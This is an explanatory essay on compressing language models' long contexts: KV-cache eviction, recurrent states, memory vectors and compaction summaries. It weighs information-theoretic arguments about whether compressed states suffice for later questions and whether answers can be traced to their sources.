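# Whether compressed internal representations of long inputs can faithfully support a model's later reasoning

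## What gets compressed, and what a faithful state would have to do

Context compression lets a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep a long input available in less computer memory. The model writes text one small piece at a time, and at every step it draws on what came before. That may be a ten-word question, or a contract, a code base and several hours of the model's own earlier work. Keeping all of this available takes a lot of memory, so engineers have built smaller substitutes. It is unclear whether a substitute still contains the information needed to answer a later question, and whether anyone can check that an answer is based on the right part of the original.

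### Tokens, attention and the cache

A model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model processes text as a list of whole numbers. The context is everything the model has received or written so far that it can use for its next output.

Most current models are transformers, or descend from them. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer each token's vector yields three more: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of the current token, $q_i$, with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, and takes an average of the values $v_j$, weighted by how well the keys match:

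$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one. This operation is called attention, and it is the only step that moves information between tokens.

*KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the two phases of generation in detail. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores the keys and values of every token in every layer in the KV cache. In the second, decoding, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and computes attention over everything there. Keeping the full cache requires no decision about what matters. The model computes new attention weights at each step from a query that did not exist when it read the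 text, so a clause that has gone unused for 50,000 tokens can still get nearly all the weight when a question about it arrives.

The price is size. Datta, Neeraj and colleagues (2026), in *ManifoldKV*, put the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, at 8.6 GB for 64K tokens. One can rebuild the figure from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the model family. The model has 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, a head being a separate copy of the attention mechanism with vectors of its own, and each vector has 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, with one key and one value per head:

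- per token: 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes
- for 65,536 tokens: 131,072 × 65,536 ≈ 8.6 billion bytes

The same text can also be stored as a list of token numbers. The vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each number fits in 17 bits, and 65,536 tokens take 65,536 × 17 / 8 ≈ 139,000 bytes, or about 140 KB. The cache is some 62,000 times larger. The model's 8 billion parameters take 16 GB at two bytes each, and the cache would exceed that at around 120,000 tokens. A provider also needs a separate cache for every conversation it serves at the same time.

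The 8.6 GB cache holds no information about the text beyond what is in the 140 KB. Magarshak (2026) states this as a lemma in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*. With the weights fixed and no randomness in the forward pass, the keys and values at position $i$ are a deterministic function of tokens 1 to $i$, so the cache is one encoding of the tokens. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in practice in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as they did without it, when everything was recomputed. The models are small, but the result should not depend on scale because it follows from the architecture.

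The cache's advantage, then, is quick access. The token list is lossless and smaller than nearly anything discussed below, but a model has to reread the whole text before it can use it. Even after a sixteenfold compression, the Llama cache would take about 540 MB, nearly 4,000 times the size of the list. The aim of a compressed state is therefore to be both small and ready for use. Disk space is never a reason to discard the original, because a system can always keep 140 KB of tokens beside whatever compressed state it works from. Many systems don't keep the tokens, though, or give the model no way to reach them.

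### Four smaller forms

A compressed state is any smaller representation of a long input that replaces the full KV cache. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) classifies roughly seventy methods and argues that two properties explain much of what goes wrong. The first is whether the method selects what to keep with the coming question available (query-aware) or without it (query-agnostic). The second is whether the system can recover what it dropped.

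**Trimmed cache.** Eviction shrinks a KV cache by deleting the entries of tokens that some rule scores as unimportant. Datta and colleagues give the general scheme: for $N$ tokens and a compression ratio $\rho$, score every token, keep the top $(1-\rho)N$ and run ordinary attention over them. The rules differ widely. H2O keeps the tokens that have drawn the most attention so far, StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, and SnapKV keeps the tokens that the end of the prompt attends to most. Eviction happens either right after the model reads the input or gradually as it writes. Most rules are query-agnostic, meaning they score tokens without using the question. SnapKV is query-aware only when the question is at the end of the prompt.

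*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (Gou, 2026) contrasts deleting cache entries, which loses them permanently, with offloading, which moves them to slower memory so the system can recall them when a query needs them. Being able to recover deleted information made a large difference in a comparison by Qasim and colleagues. Five eviction methods reproduced only 5 to 28% of the tokens that the full cache gave, while a scheme that kept one small vector per token and recomputed the deleted keys and values from it reproduced all of them. Token match counts a correct answer in other words as a miss, so the low figures show that the output changed, but not that it became wrong.

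Traces of a deleted token can also survive in the entries that remain and still affect the output. In the layers above the first, each token's entry depends on the tokens before it, because attention has already mixed them in. The entry for token 500, for example, can still carry information from token 200 after the system evicts token 200's own entry.

(A related method, quantization, deletes no token and stores every number with fewer bits. It makes the cache coarser throughout but leaves every token in its place.)

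**Recurrent state.** Some architectures never build a growing cache. A recurrent layer keeps a block of numbers of fixed size and updates it with each token; Mamba and linear attention are the best-known designs. In the simplest linear attention the state is a matrix $S$, and the layer writes and reads as follows:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad \text{output}_t = S_t\, q_t$$

The layer adds each new key-value pair to the same matrix as all earlier pairs, so pairs with similar keys interfere with each other. Two later designs change how the layer writes to this state. DeltaNet first looks up what the state already holds under a key and overwrites it, and Gated DeltaNet adds a learned gate that lets old content fade. In all these designs, training fixes the rule for writing, and the layer applies it as each token arrives, before the model has seen any question that comes later in the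 text. In general, the model cannot recover the original wording from the state and would have to read the text again. Many recent systems, such as Jamba and Kimi Linear, are hybrids that mix recurrent or windowed layers with some full-attention layers. They still carry a cache that grows with the input, but it is smaller.

**Memory vectors**, also called gist tokens, soft tokens or memory slots, are a small number of learned vectors used in place of a long passage. *When Less is More* (2026) formally defines a compressor that maps $L$ tokens to $M$ vectors, where $M$ is much smaller than $L$ and the compression rate is $L/M$. A second model, the decoder, learns to reproduce the original text from the vectors. This training objective rewards keeping some information about every part of the passage, regardless of which questions are asked later.

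*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (Li, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder of 0.6 billion parameters that turns each block of 4, 8 or 16 tokens into one vector, and a decoder of 4 billion parameters that reads the vectors in place of the text. Each encoder-decoder pair was trained on nearly 400 billion tokens. The number of vectors grows with the input, with one vector for every 4 to 16 tokens, whereas other methods fix the number in advance, in the extreme case at a single vector for a document. The encoder chooses what to keep when it reads a block, normally without seeing the question. The decoder can try to reconstruct the text from the vectors alone, but the result may not be exact. Li and colleagues also built an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools) that skims the vectors and can retrieve the original text of any block it wants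 to read in full, so it can recover details lost in compression.

**Written summary.** Agents eventually outgrow any context, and the usual remedy is compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary. In Anthropic's developer guide, *Compaction overview*, Claude writes a summary that replaces the older turns of the conversation, either when the developer requests it or automatically when the input reaches a set number of tokens. The developer can also keep the most recent turns word for word. The model chooses what to keep based on the task so far, before the next turns arrive. It can recover the dropped turns only if someone has saved the transcript and given the model a way to search it.

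Whether a summary is readable depends on the provider. OpenAI returns an encrypted compaction item that it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", though it calls the result a summary in its instructions elsewhere. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) calls such items a "provider-specific representation" in the manual for its evaluation software. An outsider cannot tell from these descriptions whether the item holds prose, vectors or both.

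### Two demands

People who call a compressed state "faithful" may mean either of two things, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

The first demand is that the state be sufficient: later questions get answers from it that are as good as answers from the full input. Colaco and Lahjouji supply the notation. Let $H$ be the full history, $Z$ the compressed state, $Q$ a later question and $Y$ its correct answer. In terms of pure information, $Z$ would be sufficient if

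$$I(Y; Z \mid Q) = I(Y; H \mid Q),$$

that is, if the state told as much about the answer as the history does, once the question is on the table. This is too weak as a working test, because the bare list of token numbers passes it and no model can answer from that list without reading it first. The practical test is in answers: put the same questions to the model with $H$ and with $Z$, and compare the errors.

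Sufficiency is always relative to a set of questions, and an average over that set can hide differences between methods. Colaco and Lahjouji point out that two methods with equal budgets and equal average error can behave quite differently on the few questions that depend on dropped material. Sufficiency is also measured against the model's performance with the full input, which is imperfect. Gou notes that models use long inputs unevenly and tend to miss evidence in the middle. A sufficient state may therefore still yield a wrong answer wherever the full input does.

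Second, the output must be traceable, meaning that someone can show which parts of the original input it causally depends on. If it depends on a certain sentence, changing or removing that sentence should change the output. When a model names its source, it may be right, but the claim still needs to be checked. Gou observes that pruned text, though still readable, can lose its connection to its source, so a system must also keep the positions, origins and dates of what it selected. Vectors are harder to trace because it is difficult to tell which facts a vector holds, or where a fact was lost when an answer fails.

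Suppose a company gives a model a sixty-page supply contract. Clause 4 lets the buyer cancel on thirty days' notice, but clause 31, forty pages later, bars the buyer from cancelling during the first year. If someone later asks whether the buyer can cancel in month six, the right answer is no.

Imagine first a system that has converted the contract into memory vectors and discarded the text. It answers "no", and it answers every other question about the contract as well as a model with all sixty pages in view, so its state is sufficient. A lawyer then wants to know what the "no" is based on. Suppose each vector blends parts of many clauses, so that removing any one vector disrupts a dozen answers. With the text gone, nobody can delete clause 31 and run the model again either. The answer may depend on clause 31, or on what the model learned in training about supply contracts, which often bind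 the buyer for a first year. Nobody can show which, so the output is not traceable. If the answer came from training, the model could repeat it for a contract that has no such exception.

Another system might keep clauses word for word, with their numbers, and drop those it scores as minor. If it keeps clause 4 but drops clause 31, which contains an exception, it could wrongly answer that the buyer can cancel on thirty days' notice. The trace would still be perfect, because removing clause 4 from the state would change the answer and removing anything else would not. A checker who followed the trace would find that clause 4 supports the answer exactly, and would discover the exception only by going back to the whole contract. I think this is the more dangerous of the two failures, because people are more likely to trust an answer with a good trace.

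Researchers disagree about both demands. On sufficiency, some argue that a fixed-size state must lose information that some later question needs, and mathematical proofs support this view. Others think a small state can be enough because later reasoning seldom needs more than a fraction of what the model has read. On traceability, some argue that compressed states can't be checked, which is a greater worry when an agent works for days from summaries of its own summaries. Others think overseers can check these states by reading their contents or by altering the input and seeing how the output changes.

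## The case that a fixed-size state must lose information a later question needs

A fixed-size state can take only a limited number of values, while the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of tokens. Beyond a certain length, at least two different inputs must leave the model in the same state, and it will then answer every later question about them identically. If a question has a different correct answer for each input, the model will be wrong about at least one of them.

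### Copying a random string

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, made this precise for a very simple task. They consider any model that is always in one of $|S|$ possible states, moves to a new state with each token by a fixed rule, and chooses its next output from the state alone. Mamba and linear attention both fit this description. The model reads a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$, followed by a marker telling it to write the string out again. What it writes depends only on its state at the marker, so it can produce at most $|S|$ different copies. There are $D^L$ equally likely strings, which gives

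$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1-\frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

A three-bit state, for example, has 8 possible values, but there are 16 four-letter strings over a two-letter alphabet, so the model fails on at least half of them.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters or the time spent on each token, so a model with a thousand times as many weights but the same size of state has the same limit.

Jelassi and colleagues give the example of a state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each, or 32,000 bits in all. A random token from a 50,000-token vocabulary takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, so the state can hold at most about 2,050 such tokens. At 2,051 tokens, there are about 42,000 times as many possible strings as possible values of the state, so even the best possible model would copy only about one string in 42,000 correctly.

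The same counting argument applies to any compressed state of limited size, including an evicted cache with a fixed budget, a fixed number of memory vectors, and a written summary. A summary of at most 2,000 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, at 17 bits each, holds no more than 34,000 bits, about as many as the state in the example.

The limit applies to transformers too, but their cache grows with the text, so they never reach it. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer that copies text by matching short sequences. In the first layer, each position combines the last few tokens into one vector that identifies the sequence ending there. In the second layer, the current position finds the earlier position with the same vector, and the model writes the token that came next. If it has just written "q f m", it finds "q f m" in the original and continues from there.

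This fails only when the same short sequence occurs twice in the original. For a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from a vocabulary of $D$, the chance that any sequence of $n$ tokens repeats is below $L^2/D^n$. With 2,051 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and sequences of three, it is less than one in 29 million. The network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text length, although the cache still grows in proportion to the text. Transformers seem to learn something similar in training. Jelassi and colleagues trained one to copy random letters, then planted repeated sequences in the test strings. Accuracy held up when the repeats were up to four letters long and fell when they were five or longer, as expected if the model matches about five letters at a time.

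### Allowing for mistakes

Copying is a strict test, because one wrong token in 2,000 counts as failure. A user is more likely to ask for one item and to accept an occasional error. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint, derives a limit for this case. In its task, called associative recall, the model reads $n$ keys, each with a value that is equally likely to be any of $V$ possibilities, and must then return the value for one key. For each key, the probability of a wrong answer must be at most $\varepsilon$.

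The derivation measures what the state "knows" by mutual information. $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. Two standard results do the work:

- **The data-processing inequality.** If a system computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. Processing can lose information about $X$ but can't create any.
- **Fano's inequality.** A guess $\hat X$ that is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ must carry at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - h(\varepsilon)$ bits about $X$. The term $h(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\varepsilon$, and it never exceeds one bit.

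Suppose the state $s$ has $M$ bits. It cannot carry more than $M$ bits about all the values together, so $I(v_1,\dots,v_n; s) \le M$. The model computes its answer for key $i$ from the state and the key. By the data-processing inequality, the state must carry at least as much information about $v_i$ as the answer does, and by Fano's inequality that is at least $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ bits. The values are independent, so what the state holds about one of them is no help with another, and the amounts add up:

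$$n\,\big[(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1\big]\le M \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\le\frac{M}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V-1}.$$

A value can be a single token or something longer. Take a phone book with random ten-digit numbers. There are $10^{10}$ possible numbers, so each takes 33.2 bits. With the 32,000-bit state from before and 10% errors, the bound is

$$n\le\frac{32{,}000}{0.9\times 33.2-1}\approx 1{,}100 \text{ entries.}$$

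Storing every number exactly would limit the book to 963 entries, so tolerating one wrong answer in ten raises the limit only slightly. The formula also gives the maximum accuracy for a book of a given size. If the book has 10,000 entries, the state has 3.2 bits for each, and the model can answer at most about 13% of lookups correctly, however its designers arrange the memory.

### The impossibility triangle

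Zhou presents the bound as part of a larger claim that a model can have any two of efficiency, compactness and strong recall, but never all three. A model is efficient if the computation for each new token does not grow with the length of the text, and compact if the size of its state does not. It has strong recall if the number of pairs it can return grows in proportion to the length of the text. Zhou sorts 52 architectures by these properties and finds none with all three. By these definitions, Mamba is efficient and compact but lacks strong recall, and a standard transformer has only strong recall.

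The proof doesn't use efficiency, though. Compactness sets the ceiling $M$, strong recall sets the information needed for each pair, and these two requirements already contradict each other. A model with a fixed-size state would face the same limit no matter how much computation it used per token.

Zhou offers a construction that is meant to be compact and have strong recall but give up efficiency. It keeps a small summary as its state, stores the full input elsewhere and rereads that input whenever a question arrives. But under the preprint's definition, a model answers from its state and the question alone, and a later passage counts an external database as part of the state, so the stored input would count too and the state would not be compact. The definition of efficiency also covers only updates to the state, so a slow reread at question time would not violate it. The triangle therefore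 reduces to a conflict between two properties, a fixed-size state and recall that grows with the text, which rereading the original avoids.

The proof also has a small gap. Zhou's definition of strong recall admits any accuracy better than chance, which is 0.002% for a 50,000-token vocabulary. But the simplified bound gives no constraint below an accuracy of about 6.4%, where $(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1$ drops to zero. The exact form of Fano's inequality covers these lower accuracies, so the conclusion still holds.

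The experiments in the preprint agree with the bound but hardly test it. One of the fixed-size states had 65,536 bits, enough in theory to store about 18,700 pairs from a 32-symbol vocabulary, but the test sequences had at most 64 tokens. The fixed-state models failed long before they could have run out of room, so the failures reflect how well the models had learned to use their states rather than the size of those states.

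### Why exact attention needs a growing cache

Transformers avoid these limits by storing keys and values for every token, and methods that shrink this KV cache rely on most of it being unnecessary. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) proves that no method can produce the same attention outputs from a much smaller memory for arbitrary keys and values. With $n$ tokens and keys and values of $d$ numbers each, computing attention takes memory proportional to $nd$ bits, provided that $d$ is at least some multiple of $\log n$.

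The proof uses a two-player game called the INDEX problem. Alice has a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, filled with zeros and ones. Bob has the position of one cell, row $i$ and column $j$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his position, and Bob must then state the value in his cell correctly at least two times in three. Because Bob could have any cell, Alice's message must carry some information about every cell, so its length must be at least proportional to $nd$.

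Now suppose someone had invented an algorithm that computes attention with a memory of only $B$ bits. Alice and Bob could use it to play the game:

1. Before the game, they agree on $n$ key vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other. The product of a key with itself is at least 0.9, and its product with any other key is at most 0.1.
2. Alice feeds the algorithm $n$ tokens. Token $i$ gets the $i$-th key, and its value vector is row $i$ of her table. She then sends Bob the algorithm's memory, which is $B$ bits long.
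3. Bob continues the run with one more token, whose query is the $i$-th key multiplied by a large constant $C$. Attention weights depend exponentially on how well query and key match, so nearly all the weight falls on token $i$. The output is close to row $i$, and Bob reads off column $j$.

Haris and Onak set $C = 2\ln n/0.8$, which is about 28 for 65,536 tokens. The weight on token $i$ is then at least $n/(n+1)$, so Bob can easily tell a one from a zero. If $B$ grew more slowly than $nd$, the players would win with a shorter message than the game requires, so no such algorithm exists. The result also holds when the algorithm only approximates attention to within a constant factor. *Time and Memory Trade-off of KV-Cache Compression in Tensor Transformer Decoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same game to prove a similar bound for a variant of attention that weighs pairs of past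 tokens.

Haris and Onak conclude that sparse attention, which developers often cite to justify eviction methods, saves memory only if something is also known about where the important tokens will be. Attention is sparse when a few tokens get most of the weight, and in the proof it is as sparse as it can be, since Bob's query puts nearly all its weight on one token. The algorithm still has to store every token because Bob could pick any of them. For the supply contract in the previous section, knowing that every question depends on a single clause would not help without also knowing which clause.

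The bound is lower for short keys, because a space with few dimensions can't hold many nearly perpendicular vectors. It falls to the order of $d\,e^d$ bits, which does not depend on the length of the text. This is unlikely to lower the requirement for real models. Llama 3.1 has keys of 128 numbers, and $e^{128}$ is larger than the length of any text by dozens of orders of magnitude, although the theorem leaves out constants that could reduce the figure considerably.

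The theorem concerns how the cache's size grows, so it leaves room for a large reduction by a constant factor. If Bob may err 10% of the time, Alice's message needs about 0.53 bits per cell by Fano's inequality. An ordinary cache uses 32 bits per cell, 16 for a number in the key and 16 for one in the value. A cache sixty times smaller would still be compatible with the bound, although the proof doesn't show how to build one.

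The value vectors are also less constrained than those in a real model. Alice can put any 128 bits into each one, whereas a language model computes all its keys and values from tokens that carry 17 bits each. The theorem therefore applies to methods that take the vectors as given, without using their link to the tokens. A method that uses this link is limited instead by the copying bound, which is much lower but still grows by 17 bits per token for random text.

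### What longer reasoning can repair

All the limits so far concern a model that answers directly. Current models often write out many steps first, which might make up for a small state. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) examined this possibility in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*. They define recurrent networks broadly enough to include Mamba, linear attention and the eviction method StreamingLLM.

Wen and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning does help recurrent networks. Under a common assumption in complexity theory, a recurrent network of constant size that writes out its steps can solve some problems that one answering directly cannot. The steps give the network more computation but no more information about the input, because it produces every step from its state. If the state no longer contains a phone number, the network cannot recover it by reasoning longer. Wen and colleagues prove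 that a recurrent network whose state grows more slowly than the input will, on long enough inputs, fail at associative recall, at returning the $i$-th token, and at deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times, however long it reasons. They add that recurrent networks can still retrieve, but only from text whose length is at most proportional to the size of their state.

A model may also need to retain many details for a problem that looks like pure reasoning, not just for looking up random items. Wen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a list of connections between $n$ points forms a tree, meaning that exactly one path links any two points. Suppose two of the points are hubs, and the list first connects each of the other points to one hub or the other. The last connection joins two non-hub points with consecutive numbers, such as 41 and 42. If they share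 a hub, this connection closes a loop and the graph is not a tree; otherwise it links the two halves and the graph is a tree. The last connection could join any consecutive pair, so a model that is always right must remember whether each pair shares a hub. For 1,000 points, that takes 997 bits.

The question doesn't mention a lookup, and the reasoning is trivial once the facts are at hand. It is difficult because a fact that seemed unimportant when the model read it turns out to decide the answer, as a clause in a contract can. But the amounts in the example are small, and the 32,000-bit state described earlier could handle about 32,000 points.

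A transformer can solve the same problem in a number of steps proportional to $n$, because it can look up each connection as it traces a path through the graph. Its written steps also stay in the cache, so its memory grows as it reasons. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) draws the same distinction for transformers that reason by repeatedly running their layers on a small hidden state instead of writing tokens. More loops give these models more computation but no more memory. Under a standard complexity assumption, they cannot solve the hardest of the problems that ordinary computers solve in reasonable time, whereas models that write out their steps can.

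Access to the original text can repair the loss, but only if the search is flexible enough. The first tool Wen and colleagues considered, which returns whatever follows a given token, is too weak. If every second token is the same comma, the tool will return a comma for nearly every query, and the model still can't find out what the 500th item was. A tool that searches by regular expressions, patterns that can describe a position or a context, is enough. A small recurrent network that can call this tool while reasoning step by step can solve every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Adding a single transformer layer at the end of the network has the same effect, but it also brings back a cache that grows with the text.

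These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Wen and colleagues tested the tree problem on small models of up to 2 million parameters. Mamba models that wrote out their reasoning got worse quickly as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 points. All the models were almost perfect with a search tool.

### The extra cost of updating a state

The bounds from counting may underestimate how much memory a model needs. They count the bits needed to store the answers, assuming the model can read the whole input before deciding what to keep. But a recurrent state, or a summary that an agent keeps revising, has to be updated as the text arrives, and the updates can require information that no question asks for.

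Suppose an agent keeps track of which purchases it may make. A manager forbids one, and later a junior colleague allows it. If the agent has stored only "forbidden", and not who issued the ban, it cannot tell whether the colleague's message should change that. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) calculates how much memory is needed in a formal model of this problem. For $K$ yes-or-no settings and $L$ levels of authority, a memory computed once from the complete history needs $K$ bits. A memory that updates with every event needs $K\log_2(2L)$ bits to always be right. With 100 settings and 8 levels, the updating memory needs 400 bits instead of 100.

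The difference can be much larger. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (2026) gives the example of counting how often something occurred in the last $n$ steps. Writing down the count takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, or 10 bits for a window of 1,000 steps. Keeping the count exact as the window moves takes memory proportional to $n$, because the model has to store whether the event occurred at each step until that step leaves the window. If a typical error of $E$ is acceptable, the main part of the memory needed falls to the order of $n/(1+E^2)$.

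### What the proofs assume

The mathematics is hard to dispute, so the disagreement is about whether real tasks resemble the ones in the proofs. All the lower bounds for recall rely on content that the model cannot predict. Zhou notes that if every value in the list were the same, the state would need to store only one. Real text is far from random, and much of the opposing case concerns how far its redundancy lowers the requirement. Haris and Onak leave open whether a cache that grows more slowly than the text could be enough on average for the keys and values that trained models produce.

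The proofs also require the state to contain enough to answer any question. Alice must prepare for every cell in the table, and the tree problem is hard only because the last connection could join any two neighbours. Someone who knew the question in advance could store the answer in a few bits. If the questions actually asked depend on only a small part of the input, a state may be sufficient to answer them even if it fails the theorem's test.

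Finally, the model cannot reread the input unless system designers allow it. Jelassi and colleagues compare models to people, who can memorize only very short sequences but can translate an entire novel if they can look back at the text.

Some of the limits nearly disappear when the content has structure. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* studies text from a known hidden Markov source, a random process that moves between a few hidden conditions and emits symbols according to the current one. A state needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to answer questions about the future with error $\varepsilon$, however far ahead those questions look, because old rounding errors fade. Generating a long continuation is harder. When the emitted symbols alone determine the state, small errors add up over $T$ steps, and for sources with two hidden conditions the requirement rises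 to the order of $\log(T/\varepsilon)$ bits. A state large enough to predict each next token well can therefore be too small to generate a long continuation accurately.

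## The case that a small state can hold what later reasoning needs

The proofs in the previous section assume that the text is unpredictable and that questions can be about any part of it. People who expect small states to work reply that users ordinarily give a model contracts, code and conversations, which are largely predictable, and then ask about a small part of them. On this view, a state can lose most of a document's exact wording and still support the reasoning that follows.

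### How much information real text carries

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, which makes it possible to calculate how much information a text holds for that model. A token with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is one bit if the model gave the token even odds, and ten bits if it gave it about one chance in a thousand. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave the $i$-th token after reading the ones before it, the total for a text of $n$ tokens is

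$$-\log_2 p_1-\log_2 p_2-\dots-\log_2 p_n.$$

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why this total is also the size of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to give likely sequences short codes and unlikely ones long codes, and the code for a whole text is about as long as this total. Anyone with the same model can then recover the text from the code without error.

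Researchers usually report the average per token, either in bits or as perplexity, which is two to the power of that average. Kim (2026), in *Polynomial Context-Truncation Sensitivity in Autoregressive Language Models*, measured a perplexity of 13.2 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on classic books. This is $\log_2 13.2 \approx 3.72$ bits per token. For a document of 100,000 tokens:

- real text at that rate: 100,000 × 3.72 = 372,000 bits, or about 47 KB
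- random tokens from Llama's vocabulary: 100,000 × 17 = 1,700,000 bits, or about 213 KB

Llama's KV cache takes about a million bits per token, so all the information in the document would fit in the space the cache uses for roughly a third of one token.

Other measurements give similar figures. *Know Your Limits* (2025) cites a transformer that compresses Wikipedia text to 0.85 bits per byte, or about 3.4 to 4.3 bits for a token of four or five bytes. The compression program gzip needs 2.58 bits per byte for the same text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) notes that ordinary compressors learn a text's patterns as they go, while a language model has learned them in advance. Better models need fewer bits. In *Real-Time Text Transmission via LLM-Based Entropy Coding over Fixed-Rate Channels* (2026), Llama 3.2 needed 38% fewer bits per character than the much older GPT-2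 on five books.

According to this argument, a compressed state has to hold only what the model cannot predict from its weights. For a supply contract, that means the parties, prices, dates and unusual terms, because the weights already provide the standard legal phrasing.

Real text needs about 4.6 times fewer bits than random tokens, but the number of bits still grows in proportion to the text's length. The 32,000-bit state from the previous section could hold about 8,600 tokens of a book instead of about 1,880 random ones from Llama's vocabulary, still far short of 100,000. Like the plain list of token numbers, the compressed file has to be turned back into a full cache before a model can use it, so the calculation doesn't show that any model could reason directly from those 372,000 bits.

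An average also hides large differences between tokens. Magarshak notes that a new name, a sudden change of topic or an unusual word carries far more bits than the text around it, so a document full of account numbers would compress much less than a novel. And the number of bits in a word has little to do with its importance. If a model reading a contract gives "not" a one-in-eight chance of coming next, the word adds only three bits, but losing it reverses the clause.

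### How much a question needs

A question rarely depends on everything in a document. Colaco and Lahjouji define the information that a task requires as

$$I^*(Q) = I(Y; H \mid Q),$$

the number of bits that the history $H$ contributes to the answer $Y$ once the question $Q$ is known. It can never exceed the information in the answer itself, which gives some simple upper limits:

- whether the buyer can cancel in month six (yes or no): 1 bit
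- which of eight categories a report belongs to: 3 bits
- a ten-digit phone number: 33 bits
- a 300-token summary, at 3.72 bits per token: about 1,100 bits

Even the summary needs only 0.3% of the information in a 100,000-token document. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that the achievable compression is inversely proportional to $I^*(Q)$, the information the task needs. By this argument, inputs should compress well for classification and summaries of repetitive prose, but badly for exact lookup and questions that combine several retrieved facts. They use this to explain why an eviction method can be almost lossless on summarisation but fail at retrieval.

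The size of the answer can't be the whole explanation, though. A phone number is only 33 bits, but a state made before the question arrives must hold the whole phone book, which takes 332,000 bits for the 10,000 entries in the earlier example. A classifier gets the same question about every document and can discard everything else. The relevant quantity for a state made in advance is therefore the information needed for all the questions that might follow, taken together:

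$$I(Y_1,\dots,Y_m; H \mid Q_1,\dots,Q_m).$$

This joint amount can be much smaller than the sum of its parts, because many answers follow from the same few facts. Suppose nearly everything people ask about the sixty-page supply contract follows from 200 facts of 20 bits each. A state would need 4,000 bits to hold them, while the whole contract, at perhaps 40,000 tokens, holds about 149,000 bits. One can therefore accept every proof in the previous section and still expect a state of this size to work.

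The weak point is the choice of which 200 facts to keep. Clause 31's ban on cancelling in the first year matters to almost none of the questions people ask about the contract, but it determines the answer to the one about month six. A system that keeps the facts most questions need would have good average accuracy but could still drop the ban.

### How quickly distant text stops mattering

If a model's predictions depended equally on everything it had read, no short state could support them. Kim measured how much they actually depend on distant text. For each test passage, a model predicted the next token twice, once with the full context and once with only the last $w$ tokens, which kept their original positions. Kim compared the two predictions by their total variation distance, half the sum of the differences in probability over all tokens:

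$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)|.$$

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

The main experiment used 1,024-token passages, 100 from classic books and 100 from Python code, with windows of 2 to 256 tokens. The distance fell roughly as a power of the window size, $C\,w^{-\alpha}$. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, $\alpha$ was 0.44 on books and 0.38 on code. For the 3-billion-parameter model of the same family, it was about 0.58 on books. The same pattern held in a separate run on the smallest model, with passages of 16,500 tokens and windows of up to 8,192.

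Kim derives a limit on the memory needed from this pattern. To keep the average distance below $\varepsilon$, choose $w$ so that $C\,w^{-\alpha}\le\varepsilon$, which gives

$$w = \left\lceil \left(\frac{C}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\alpha} \right\rceil.$$

This formula doesn't depend on the document's length. If the pattern continues to hold, a model that has read a million tokens needs no larger window than one that has read ten thousand, as the case for a fixed-size state requires. Kim acknowledges that the result nearly restates the measured decline. A matching lower bound applies only to methods that keep nothing but recent text, and it rests on a further assumption that Kim did not test. A summary or recurrent state that carries older information forward might do better than the formula, but this is an open question.

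The distance falls slowly as the window grows. With $\alpha=0.44$, halving it takes a window nearly five times as long, and reducing it tenfold takes one almost 190 times as long. Many theoretical analyses assume that the influence of old text falls exponentially, in which case a few dozen tokens would be enough, but an exponential curve fitted the data worse than a power law in both domains.

Prediction quality recovers faster than one would expect from these figures, because small changes in the probabilities have little effect on it. When Kim kept only 512 tokens, the first few and the most recent, perplexity on books was within 3% of the full-cache value, but it was above 3,000 when the 512 tokens were chosen at random.

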